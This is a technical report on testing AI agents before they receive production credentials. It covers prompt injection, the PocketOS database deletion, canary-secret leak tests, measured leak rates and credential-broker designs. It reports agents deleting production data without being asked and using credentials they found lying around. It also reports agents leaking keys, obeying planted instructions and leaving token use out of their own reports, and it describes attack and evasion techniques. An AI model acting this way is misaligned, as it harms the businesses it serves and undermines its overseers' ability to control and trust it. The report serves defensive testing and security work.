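# Conditions for granting production credentials to autonomous AI agents

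## Production credentials and how agents come to misuse them

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it in a loop and lets it call tools, for example to read a file, run a command or send a request to another company's server. Businesses want agents to deploy software, edit customer records and move money. This work requires a production credential, which is a key, token, password or certificate that gives access to live systems and real data. Many organizations have already given agents such credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 85% reported agents in production environments and 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for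 the survey and helped write the questions.

The tests an agent should pass before it gets a production credential depend on how these credentials work and how agents have misused them so far.

### Production, staging and the credentials between them

Production is the set of systems that real customers use. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* explains that production should stay online as much as possible, because customers lose access and the business loses money whenever it stops. Staging is a copy of those systems for trying out changes, where a mistake should do little harm. The two often run at the same hosting company, under the same customer account, and respond to the same commands. In such a setup, a program in staging stays out of production mostly because its credentials do not work there.

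Passwords are the most familiar credentials, but programs more often use API keys. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to a service's application programming interface (API), the set of requests the service accepts from other software. A token is a similar string that a service issues after a login, usually with an expiry date and a list of permissions. A certificate ties a name to a public key, and its holder proves a right to it by using the matching private key, which never has to be sent.

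Most API keys and many tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. Sender-constrained tokens also require proof that the presenter holds a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

A server makes two checks before it acts on a request. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what that party may do. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A hospital badge, for example, can correctly identify a cleaner and still not open the drug cupboard. Bearer credentials provide weak authentication because, as Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) puts it, the shared secret proves possession of a string and not identity. The scope alone must therefore limit what anyone holding the credential can do.

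### Where a credential can sit in an agent

The language model in an agent takes in text and produces text. It has no disk or network connection of its own, so during a task a credential normally reaches it in the text it receives, which engineers call its context. A key enters the context when a user pastes it into the chat, someone writes it into the standing instructions, or the agent opens a file that contains it. The model can then repeat the key, like any other text, in an answer, a note attached to a code change or a later command. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company has already received the key.

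The model runs inside a harness, a program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness needs its own credentials, such as the key for the model service, and often reads them from a configuration file. Many harnesses also save transcripts, which can include keys that passed through the model's context.

The harness runs as a process, which is a running program that operates under a user account. When that account is a developer's, ordinary file permissions do not distinguish the agent from the developer, so the process can open any file the developer can unless something confines it. The process also inherits environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers habitually put keys in them.

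Tools can also hold credentials. A command-line program for a cloud service may save its login on disk, and a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, may keep a token in its settings. Keeping a credential in the tool is better than putting it in the model's context, since the model can use the tool without seeing the credential. A broker also keeps the credential out of the context, but holds it in a separate trusted program that makes authenticated requests for the agent. Storing a login in a tool protects very little if the agent can also run arbitrary shell commands under the developer's account, because it may read the saved login.

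TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays an account from the security vendor NordLayer, without naming the company involved, in which a credential moves through several of these places. An engineer told a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project without the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables instead. No outside source confirms the details, but none of the steps is unusual.

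### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A harness gives the model the user's request and the contents of web pages or emails in a single stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a company asks its agent to summarize the day's support tickets, and one ticket contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the model follows it and the harness runs the resulting call, the ticket's author has controlled the agent without logging in.

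A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody induces to use it for a party who lacks that authority. An employee who has no access to payroll might ask the finance agent, which does, for a chart of salaries with names attached. The payroll database checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and returns the figures. Both checks have passed, and the wrong person has the data. Nobody hid an instruction anywhere, so a filter for prompt injection would have found nothing. (The agent in the ticket example is a confused deputy as well, and there prompt injection is the means.)

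Both ideas assume someone on the other side who wants something. The best-known credential failure of 2026 had no such person in it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It hosted its database with the cloud provider Railway and used Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Both accounts of the deletion of its production data on Friday 24 April 2026 come from interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion, when his data was still missing and he had already informed his lawyers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side after the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which also recommends Railway's own tools for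 agents.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to get around the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of persistent storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would let it do so and, according to Crane, found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains from the command line.

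But the token authorized every operation in Railway's API, including deleting production volumes, and Crane writes that nothing in the process of creating it warned him of this. The agent used the token to send a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's server worked as designed throughout. The token was genuine and its scope covered the volume, so the request passed both checks. Abdelwahab says the API executed it just as it would have executed a command from an automated release script. The API required no confirmation. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API did not. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that API deletion was immediate and permanent and that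 this was documented.

The two sides contradict each other on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a separate login scheme for outside applications. A customer can limit a project token to one environment. He concedes that the flow steered people towards the broadest token. If his list is right, PocketOS could have used a token limited to staging, which would have failed against the production volume. But the account, workspace and project tokens limit where the holder can act, but not what type of action it can take. Crane wanted a token that could only edit domains, and Abdelwahab's answer does not refute him on that point.

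Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane writes that the same call deleted them, and quotes Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored a copy three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site whether or not a customer sets any up, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable in the interface. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The loss was therefore temporary, but PocketOS did not control the copy that saved it, and for more than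 thirty hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. He also promised to review how the product presents token scopes. The delay is valuable because it makes this mistake reversible. However, a stray account-wide token would still authorize the deletion, and the delay does not protect against an agent that copies data out or overwrites records one at a time.

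### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane treats this as an admission, and much of the press coverage led with it.

The agent's reply is poor evidence of why it made the call. The model wrote the reply afterwards, in answer to a question that invited self-blame, presumably with the rules, the command and the outcome already in its context. Given that material, it would probably have written a fluent account of broken rules whatever had caused the call. The quoted rule is also narrower than the reply suggests. It covers destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and the agent had used no git command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself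 Further in Confession* objected that a chatbot cannot confess to anything and that nobody should expect it to assign fault accurately.

Research on models' explanations of themselves mostly supports that caution. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection and that a tendency to please the user can produce coherent but misleading reasons. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six models judged the age of a text's author and then explained their judgments after learning the answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in the blind condition. The task is very different from running commands on a server, but the result suggests that a model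 can describe an error fluently without understanding it.

However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that one model predicted another's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations, and that for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore carry some information about how a model tends to decide, which is useful across many cases but is weak evidence about a single one. An investigator of the PocketOS deletion would learn more from the sequence of tool calls, because it records which file the agent opened, which token it took, and what it sent and when.

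Crane's conclusion does not depend on the confession. He says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both warned against destructive operations, and that enforcement has to be built into the token system and the API because a model may not follow written instructions. Neither those rules, whatever their exact wording, nor anything else stopped the request.

### NIST's diagnosis

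The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been gathering views on the same weaknesses. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo drew on the replies for an August 2026 NIST post, *Back to the Future*, which argues that companies are repeating with agents the mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove, and names five.

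People share their own credentials with agents. The service then cannot distinguish the agent from the person, so nobody can establish afterwards which of them acted. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of respondents said their agents rely on shared service accounts, 31% said agents operate under human identities, and 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

Companies also give agents long-lived keys, because a static key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such keys turn up unprotected in configuration files, markdown documents and logs, which agents routinely read. In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 professionals, commissioned by the identity vendor Strata, 44% were using or planning to use static API keys for agents. Biometric Update cites a 46% figure for shared API keys from a survey by Gravitee,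 which sells API management software. All three sponsors sell remedies for the problem their surveys measure, and the questions differ, so the results do not establish a trend, though they all indicate that the practice is common.

Broad access can also lead to misuse, because an agent with a general instruction may try several routes to its goal, including ones that use permissions a human employee would never touch. NIST also warns, with direct relevance to testing, that even an agent with tightly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an orphaned credential, meaning one that nobody manages anymore. In the PocketOS case, giving the agent narrower permissions would have made no difference as long as it could still reach the other token.

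The fourth mistake is running agents under local user accounts, which lets the agent impersonate the user and encourages people to keep static credentials in local files. According to Railway, the PocketOS token was on a developer's machine. As a remedy, NIST suggests a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer.

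Last, companies rely too much on human approval. People who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, and an agent that can ask its user questions can also ask for a password.

The post is expert judgment based on public comments and conversations with industry. It does not count incidents, so it cannot show which of the five does the most damage. The PocketOS case closely fits three of them, since it involved a long-lived key with broad access on a developer's computer, but it provides little evidence about the other two.

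### What a test before the grant has to answer

The PocketOS failures, and the gaps that the case left unexamined, give a tester these questions.

- Can the agent keep a secret that it is able to read? The PocketOS token lay in a plain file and the agent used it. Neither account reports that the agent disclosed it to an outsider, and with no attacker present, nothing put that to the test.
- Can the agent do its work without holding the credential at all? Here the token was readable text that fitted straight into a request, so reading it was enough to wield it.
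- Can another process pass as the agent? Railway's API could not tell the agent from a release script or from Crane himself. The reverse case, in which some other program presents the agent's credential, did not arise, but a bearer token would have allowed it.
- What does the agent do with real authority when a task goes wrong? The deletion began with an ordinary obstacle in staging. A test in which every step succeeds would never have revealed the behaviour.
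- What exactly does a human approval cover? Nobody approved the PocketOS deletion, so the case leaves open whether a person shown only an opaque volume identifier would have recognized it as production, or whether a yes to one deletion would have let a different one through.
- Does the record of the agent's actions show what happened, and would it reveal an alteration? The public argument turned largely on a text that the agent wrote about itself. Neither side disputed the command that Crane published, so the integrity of the logs never came into question.
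- How much does the credential permit, for how long, and how fast can its owner withdraw it? The token outlived its purpose and reached the entire account. Revocation, which makes a credential stop working before it expires, could not have helped once the request was on its way: nine seconds is too short for a person to notice, let alone act.

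## Testing whether an agent can keep a secret

An agent that can read a credential can also disclose it, often in a step that does not look like disclosure. The model, the harness or the operating system controls each route by which a credential can leave. A tester needs to know which one controls each route, because improving the model's behaviour cannot stop the harness from copying a credential.

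### How a credential gets out

The model is responsible for what it writes, including its answers, tool-call arguments and generated files. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 406 tasks for OpenClaw, an always-on agent that runs on its user's own computer, and for two related platforms. Some of these tasks can expose credentials without an attacker. In some, the agent needs a password to debug a database connection. The user later asks for an onboarding document in the same conversation, and the document can include the password, which is still in the model's context. Others ask the agent to summarise a project's configuration in an online document and email it to colleagues, and the credentials are included in the arguments of both tool calls.

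Generated files carry the same risk. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages of code and written instructions for an agent, and found 107 with credentials written directly into their files. About 72% of these showed signs of AI assistance in their development history, though that does not establish that the AI tool inserted the credentials.

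The harness is responsible for what it copies into the model's context, which usually includes everything printed by a program the agent runs. Among skills that leaked through carelessness, Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 of 1,371 separate faults to printed output, mostly debugging statements that developers forgot to remove. An error message can leak a secret the same way, for example when a failed login prints the whole database address, including the password. The program writes that message, but the harness could remove the password before passing it on. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists error messages, conversation history, logs, memory and generated code as places that can hold copies of a key after someone pastes it into a chat.

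The harness also includes logs. OpenClaw masks credentials on screen but, according to Niu and colleagues, writes the full arguments of every tool call to a file. If a user later asks what went wrong, the agent may read that file and repeat the credentials.

Saved memory depends on both the model, which selects what to note down, and the harness, which loads the notes into later sessions. In tests of browser agents, *AgentTell* (2026) found that agents recorded a secret in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. In both conditions, agents later leaked the secret in more than 80% of the cases where they had recorded it. The secrets were facts about the user, such as an occupation, and models may treat passwords more carefully.

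The operating system by default copies environment variables to every program the agent starts, and the model plays no part in this. The harness can prevent it by passing on a shorter list of variables. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials, and lists secrets that any subprocess can read as one of the four kinds of failure behind them. Dhuri (2026) made this mistake in an experiment on coding agents, described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. His harness left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment, and in one run the agent listed its variables and printed all four keys.

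### The canary test, step by step

A canary secret is a fake credential planted in a test so that the tester can detect any disclosure or use of it. If every location holds a different canary, the tester can also tell where a leaked string came from.

1. Build a copy of the deployment that contains no real credentials. It should run the same harness, with the same settings, as the agent will use in production, because a harness written for the test may lack the memory or logs through which the real one leaks. Mock services should accept the fake credentials. Otherwise the first failed login reveals that they are fake, and later behaviour may change.

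2. Plant a distinct canary in the standing instructions, each configuration file, the environment variables, the tools' saved logins, the agent's memory and its old logs. Each canary should look like a real key of its type and have a random part that is unique to the location and the trial. Chen and colleagues put marked credentials into environment variables, configuration files and program arguments, and could trace each disclosure to a particular skill and run.

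3. Add credentials that nobody gave the agent but that it could find. In one of Dhuri's set-ups, the token for the job had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, while a token with much broader access lay in a file that the task did not need. The PocketOS agent met much the same temptation. Any use of such a token is a failure, even for a harmless status check.

4. Write down where each canary may legitimately go. A database password has to reach the database, so a detector that flags every appearance will mostly raise false alarms. After their instruments flagged 1,427 skills, Chen and colleagues reviewed them by hand and cleared 907, largely because the skill had declared the transmission and needed it.

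5. Check the detectors. The tester sends a canary through every channel on purpose and confirms that each one raises an alarm, then confirms that the agent can complete a task that needs a credential. Kenney and colleagues paired their checks in a similar way, with one request that had to succeed and others that must not carry the credential. Without such a pair, a clean result looks the same as a test machine with no network connection.

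6. Run ordinary tasks many times, each from a fresh copy. They should include failed logins, conversations that change subject, and a restart followed by a question about earlier work.

7. Repeat the tasks with hostile content, and keep these results separate. The choice of attacks depends on who could reach the agent. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish attackers who can only alter outside material, such as a web page, from those who can type into the agent's input and those who can change its memory or its model. The tester should also include requests that contain no suspicious command, such as a fake login page.

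8. Record every output as it occurs, along with every attempt to use a canary. Chen and colleagues captured network traffic, calls to the operating system, file changes and printed text. A scan of the files left at the end is too little, because, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, an agent can leak through temporary output that nothing preserves. The agent's own report is no substitute either. In Dhuri's experiment an agent used a stray token in nine runs and left it out of its final message in three of them.

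9. Search the recordings for altered copies as well as exact ones.

A plain text search can miss altered copies of a key, such as one written in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits. Chen and colleagues found encoding tricks of this sort in 34 of 83 malicious skills. The tester therefore has to decode Base64, hexadecimal and web-address escapes, unpack compressed files, and repeat the process on whatever comes out. Joining successive messages to the same destination helps catch a key sent in pieces.

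To find partial copies, the tester can search for every run of eight characters from the random part of the canary. Eight random letters and digits allow about 218 trillion combinations, so a given fragment has roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of appearing by accident in a billion random characters. The search must exclude the fixed opening that all keys of one type share.

No search will catch every disguised key, because an agent could describe the key in words or apply a cipher that an attacker supplied. The tester should therefore also examine any message to an address that the task did not call for. Some credentials are used to sign requests and are never sent in them, so only the mock service can detect their use, by checking the signature.

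The agent passes if no canary reaches a place outside its list, the agent uses only credentials it was given, and it completes legitimate tasks at a rate set beforehand. The last condition excludes an agent that keeps secrets by doing nothing. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that watched an inbox containing both phishing messages and genuine requests. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of the phishing cases but failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests.

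### Measured leak rates

Most published measurements involve an attacker, and one of the largest mixes hostile content with ordinary requests. The table keeps the conditions apart.

| Study | Agents and trials | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3,156 skills, three runs each with Claude Code | No attacker | 200 carelessly written skills exposed a credential in at least two runs |
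| Dhuri | Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with DeepSeek, 45 runs in total | No attacker; a stray token within reach | The token reached the service in 9 runs |
| Niu and colleagues | 15 pairs of platform and model, 146 tasks each | Ordinary requests and hostile content together | Leaks in 4.8% to 67.8% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | The same skills, three more runs each | Outside content asks for the key | 237 further careless skills exposed a credential at least once |
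| Niu and colleagues | The same 15 pairs, 100 tasks each | A malicious skill | The attack succeeded in 18% to 77% of tasks |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 7 models, 256 phishing scenarios, three runs | The user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in | Leaks in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 7 models, 128 phishing scenarios, three runs | The agent sorts an inbox; nobody asks it to log in | Leaks in 1.8% for both Claude models and 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B |
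| Dhuri | The same three agents, 15 runs | A planted instruction to post the token | 2 runs posted it |

The figures for accidental disclosure are the weakest. Chen and colleagues counted faulty skills, so they measured how often an add-on is unsafe, not how often a task leaks a secret. They also state that 466 of the 520 affected skills expose credentials in normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 237 that did so consistently only under attack. In Dhuri's experiment, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model used the stray token nine times in 15 runs, while the other two agents never used it in 30. He could not tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference, and he had switched off the permission prompts that these products normally show.

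The 67.8% leak rate that Niu and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw is not a rate of accidents either. Some of the tasks contain planted messages. In others, the user asks to see everything in the project's configuration and the agent shows it. Niu and colleagues count this as a leak. A company could reasonably disagree, although the key does enter the chat history.

Observations outside the laboratory show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that matched the pattern of an API key. Nobody confirmed that the keys worked. A survey of public code, cited in *Agent Authenticator*, found that only 2,117 of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files were valid.

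The phishing results come from a better controlled test. Ahmed and colleagues paired every deceptive page with a legitimate one and judged disclosure by what the server received. Their strict definition of a leak includes sending a password to the correct site over an unencrypted connection. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 90.6% of such cases when the user asked it to log in. These cases made up one eighth of the phishing scenarios, and excluding them would lower its overall leak rate from 31.2% to about 23%. Sending a password unencrypted is still a fault, but the lower figure is more relevant to a company worried mainly about impostor sites.

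The tester must record what agents do, because a test that scored them only on whether they noticed an attack could pass one that gave away its token. In one of the runs where an agent obeyed a planted instruction, OpenCode sent its token to the planted address and then said in its final message that the request was questionable. It explained that it had complied because the address belonged to the local test service.

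### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent leaks in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another. The chance of no leak in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. After 300 trials without a leak, the bound is 0.99%. To support a claim that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the tester needs 29,956 such trials.

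A bound of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds. An agent that does a thousand tasks a day could leak ten times a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. Smaller tests establish very little. In several of Dhuri's conditions no agent crossed the line in 15 runs, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 18%. (He reports 20% to 22%, because he uses two-sided intervals, which allow only 2.5% at the upper end.)

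Repeating a test until the agent passes also makes the calculation invalid. An agent with a true leak rate of 1% passes a batch of 300 about 5% of the time, but has about a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten. After a leak is found and repaired, the tester should run a complete new batch and report the failed batch alongside it.

The trials must also resemble the agent's future work and be independent of each other. Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one. When Ahmed and colleagues ran their 256 login scenarios three times, Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate was the same each time to one decimal place, which suggests that mostly the same scenarios failed. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the scenario alone determines the outcome, the effective n is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

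The formula does not apply to checks that the tester selected by hand. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes against a credential vault made by their own company, and every probe gave the secure result. The formula would give a bound of 17% for n = 16, but they rightly decline to report a confidence interval because the probes were not sampled from any population. The results show only that the tested routes were closed on the day of the test.

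### Attackers who adapt

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. If an agent leaks the secret in response to 1% of hostile emails, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of obtaining it. This follows from the same equation that gave the tester's bound.

That calculation still assumes that each email is drawn independently from a fixed set. A capable attacker reads the agent's replies, drops what failed and changes what nearly worked, so each attempt depends on the ones before it and the leak rate is no longer constant. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 always extracts the key and the others never do. A test of 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of finding nothing, but an attacker who finds the successful wording by refining earlier attempts can then reuse it with a leak rate of 100%.

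The benchmarks in the table are easier tests because Niu et al. and Ahmed et al. generated their scenarios in advance, and no attacker revised a message after it failed. Their rates therefore probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. A company that expects such attackers should hire people to attack the agent, let them adapt, and report how many attempts and how much time they had. If the attackers fail, the result applies only to that team with that many attempts and that much time, and it can't be converted into a leak rate.

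Canaries that a company leaves in production as an alarm have a similar weakness. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) calculates the chance that an attacker who sees m real credentials and k canaries, and tries one at random, will touch a canary. Before allowing for missed alarms, the chance is k/(m + k), or 90% with nine canaries and one real key. But an attacker who can see which key the release script loads will take that one, and the chance falls towards zero. This problem does not arise in a test run before credentials are granted, because every credential in the test is fake.

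### Can a model learn to keep secrets?

Instructions do change behaviour. In one part of Dhuri's experiment, some runs included a rules file that prohibited agents from using any credential they had not been given for the task. OpenCode sent the stray token to the service in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it. Five runs is a small sample, and in one of the runs with the rule the agent still took an administrator's token from a backup file and sent it with a request to a destructive function. A filter outside the agent blocked the request.

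An instruction's wording strongly affects how often agents leak credentials and how many legitimate tasks they complete. When Ahmed and colleagues had users request a login, asking agents to be cautious lowered leaks for every model, but mostly by making the agents reluctant to act. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, and its completion of legitimate tasks fell by 46.9. Giving the agent the official address and telling it to compare addresses worked much better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more legitimate tasks than before. Most models improved on both measures with this help, so security does not always reduce usefulness. But 22.4% is far too high for a production credential, and the instruction did not stop agents from sending passwords to the right site over an unencrypted connection.

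Evidence about training is less direct. On OpenClaw's data-leak tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked in 8.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 67.8%. The two models differ in many ways besides their training on secrets, but the gap shows that the choice of model can prevent most of the leaks in a given set of tasks. Fewer accidental leaks mean fewer keys to replace, and an attacker who needs many attempts is more likely to be noticed.

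The advantage does not hold reliably under other conditions. On SeClaw, a related platform with extra security measures, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 14.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose to 17.1%. Niu and colleagues trace some of the SeClaw leaks to a notification tool with a required message field, where models put the credential. On another platform, when the user asked the agent to run a harmful script contained in a skill, Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in 8 of 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 declined, possibly because Claude follows instructions more faithfully.

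A leak rate therefore applies only to one combination of model, harness, settings and tasks, and that combination can change without anyone intending it. Dhuri planned to test Codex CLI with a particular model, but his command omitted the model's name, so the program used its default. Gemini CLI recorded two different model names in each of 62 steps. A company that tests an agent in March may be running a different model in April, and the 300 clean trials do not measure the new model's leak rate.

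An enforced boundary does not depend on how the model responds to a piece of text. If an operating system denies an account access to a file, it denies every attempt, however persuasive the email that prompted it. The rule can contain mistakes, but an engineer can read it and test it directly. A boundary also protects only what its rules cover. The filter in Dhuri's experiment stopped all 11 requests to forbidden functions but let the stray token through on requests to permitted ones, because nobody had written a rule about the token.

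The clearest comparison comes from skills that contain a malicious plugin, code that the harness loads into its own process. In tests by Niu and colleagues, the plugin copied credentials as soon as the agent started, before the model had received any text. It succeeded in every trial on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, the third platform, with all five models. It never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins, but SeClaw's users also lose the plugins' legitimate functions. Keeping credentials from an agent applies the same approach with less loss of function, since the agent can often do its work without access to the secret.

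## Letting an agent use a credential it never sees

The agent asks a broker for an operation and receives the result, and only the broker holds the key to the service. The idea is older than agents, and *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) names credential helpers and proxies that add login details to outgoing requests as precedents. A broker suits agents well because they read text written by strangers, which may ask them for the key.

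### One request through a broker

Suppose a coding agent is reporting a bug by opening an issue in a company's GitHub repository. The agent names the operation and supplies a title and text, but no key. In the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code receives only the identifier of a connector, a stored record that pairs a service with its credential. Ghosh's broker lets the agent write an ordinary web request with a placeholder where the key belongs, so existing software works unchanged. Either way, the model has no key to repeat in a chat, a file or a log.

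The broker then identifies the program making the request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that gets this information from the operating system and ignores any name in the message. This stops one agent from claiming another's permissions, and it needs its own test. CapSeal also requires each call to carry a current timestamp, a rising sequence number and a value that no earlier call has used, so a program that has recorded a permitted call cannot send it again.

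Next, the broker checks the request against its policy. A web request has a method, such as GET to read something or DELETE to remove it, and a path, which is the part of the address after the host name. A rule that covers only the host is too loose. Zhao (2026) points out in *Aegis OS* that an agent whose token works anywhere on GitHub's API can publish private code as a gist, a GitHub page that anyone can read. Zhao's broker limits the token to certain methods and to paths that start with the prefix for Acme's repositories. It also simplifies each path before checking it, because a path such as `/repos/acme/../../gists` starts with the right prefix but leads to `/gists`, since each pair of dots moves up one level.

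The broker adds the credential only at this point. CapSeal rejects any login header the agent has supplied, so an agent can't insert an attacker's key and send company data to the attacker's account at the same service. Ghosh's broker puts the real key into one designated header and blocks it everywhere else in the request. Otherwise, an agent could put the placeholder in the text of the issue, and the broker would publish the key there.

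The broker takes the destination from its own configuration, so a persuasive email cannot change where the key goes. However, whoever controls a host name can point it to a different machine after the broker checks it but before the broker connects. Ghosh's broker therefore looks up the name once, rejects internal addresses and connects to the address it checked.

When the response arrives, the broker removes any copy of the credential before passing the response to the agent. Ghosh's version searches for the plain value and for several encodings, including Base64 and hexadecimal. Some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, so without this step the agent could receive the credential.

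Finally, the broker records the caller, the operation, the destination and the outcome, but not the key. Recording prevents nothing at the time. If the broker holds the only copy of the credential, however, its record covers every use, and the company can tell the agent's requests from everyone else's. (How to build a record that reveals tampering is a separate matter.)

### Three designs

In CapSeal, a research prototype, the agent first asks for a limited permission and receives a handle, a reference that works only in the session that obtained it. Corvic Security Vault, the commercial product that Kenney and colleagues tested, attaches a stored credential to requests for one configured service. The third design comes from *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment for running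 a program, and the broker runs beside it in a sidecar, a second container that shares the agent's local network address.

| | CapSeal | Corvic Security Vault | Healthcare sidecar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | A request for a permission, then calls that use its handle | A web request, using a connector the agent has been given | A web request to a local address |
| What the broker restricts | For HTTP: method, host, path, headers, size and structure of the body. For SSH: host, user, command, arguments and output | The host that receives the credential | Destination, request rate and size |
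| Stage | Prototype | Product in use | Planned replacement for the existing set-up |
| Evidence | Scripted trials on local servers | 16 probes through two connectors | An audit of the old set-up |

The designs differ most in how far they narrow what the agent can do. A CapSeal permission can specify the structure of the request body, so a permission to ask a model for a completion doesn't cover other kinds of request to the same host. The sidecar checks each request's destination and size. Kenney and colleagues tested whether the vault restricts the credential to its host, and they make no claim about finer rules.

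CapSeal is also the only one of the three with a design for SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine. Developers often use a local service that signs login requests, which lets a program use an SSH key without reading it. Jin and colleagues reject this because an agent with access to such a service can log in wherever the key works. Their broker runs the remote command itself. It accepts only approved commands with a limited number of arguments, and it compares the server's public key with a stored copy so that another server cannot impersonate the real one. Workflows that depend on the signing service have to change.

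### What the CapSeal trials found

The abstract of *CapSeal* describes only an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports results. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that give the agent the credential directly. They used six scenarios, three for HTTP and three for SSH, each with fixed prompts and a scripted driver. For each protocol, one scenario was legitimate work, one was an attempt to extract the credential, and one was an attempt to use it outside its permitted range.

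In the HTTP extraction scenario, both baselines disclosed the key every time and CapSeal never did. The systems did not differ on any other security result, since none disclosed the SSH key or allowed any unauthorized use. The trials therefore provide no evidence that CapSeal's policy checks prevent misuse, because the same attempts also failed without them.

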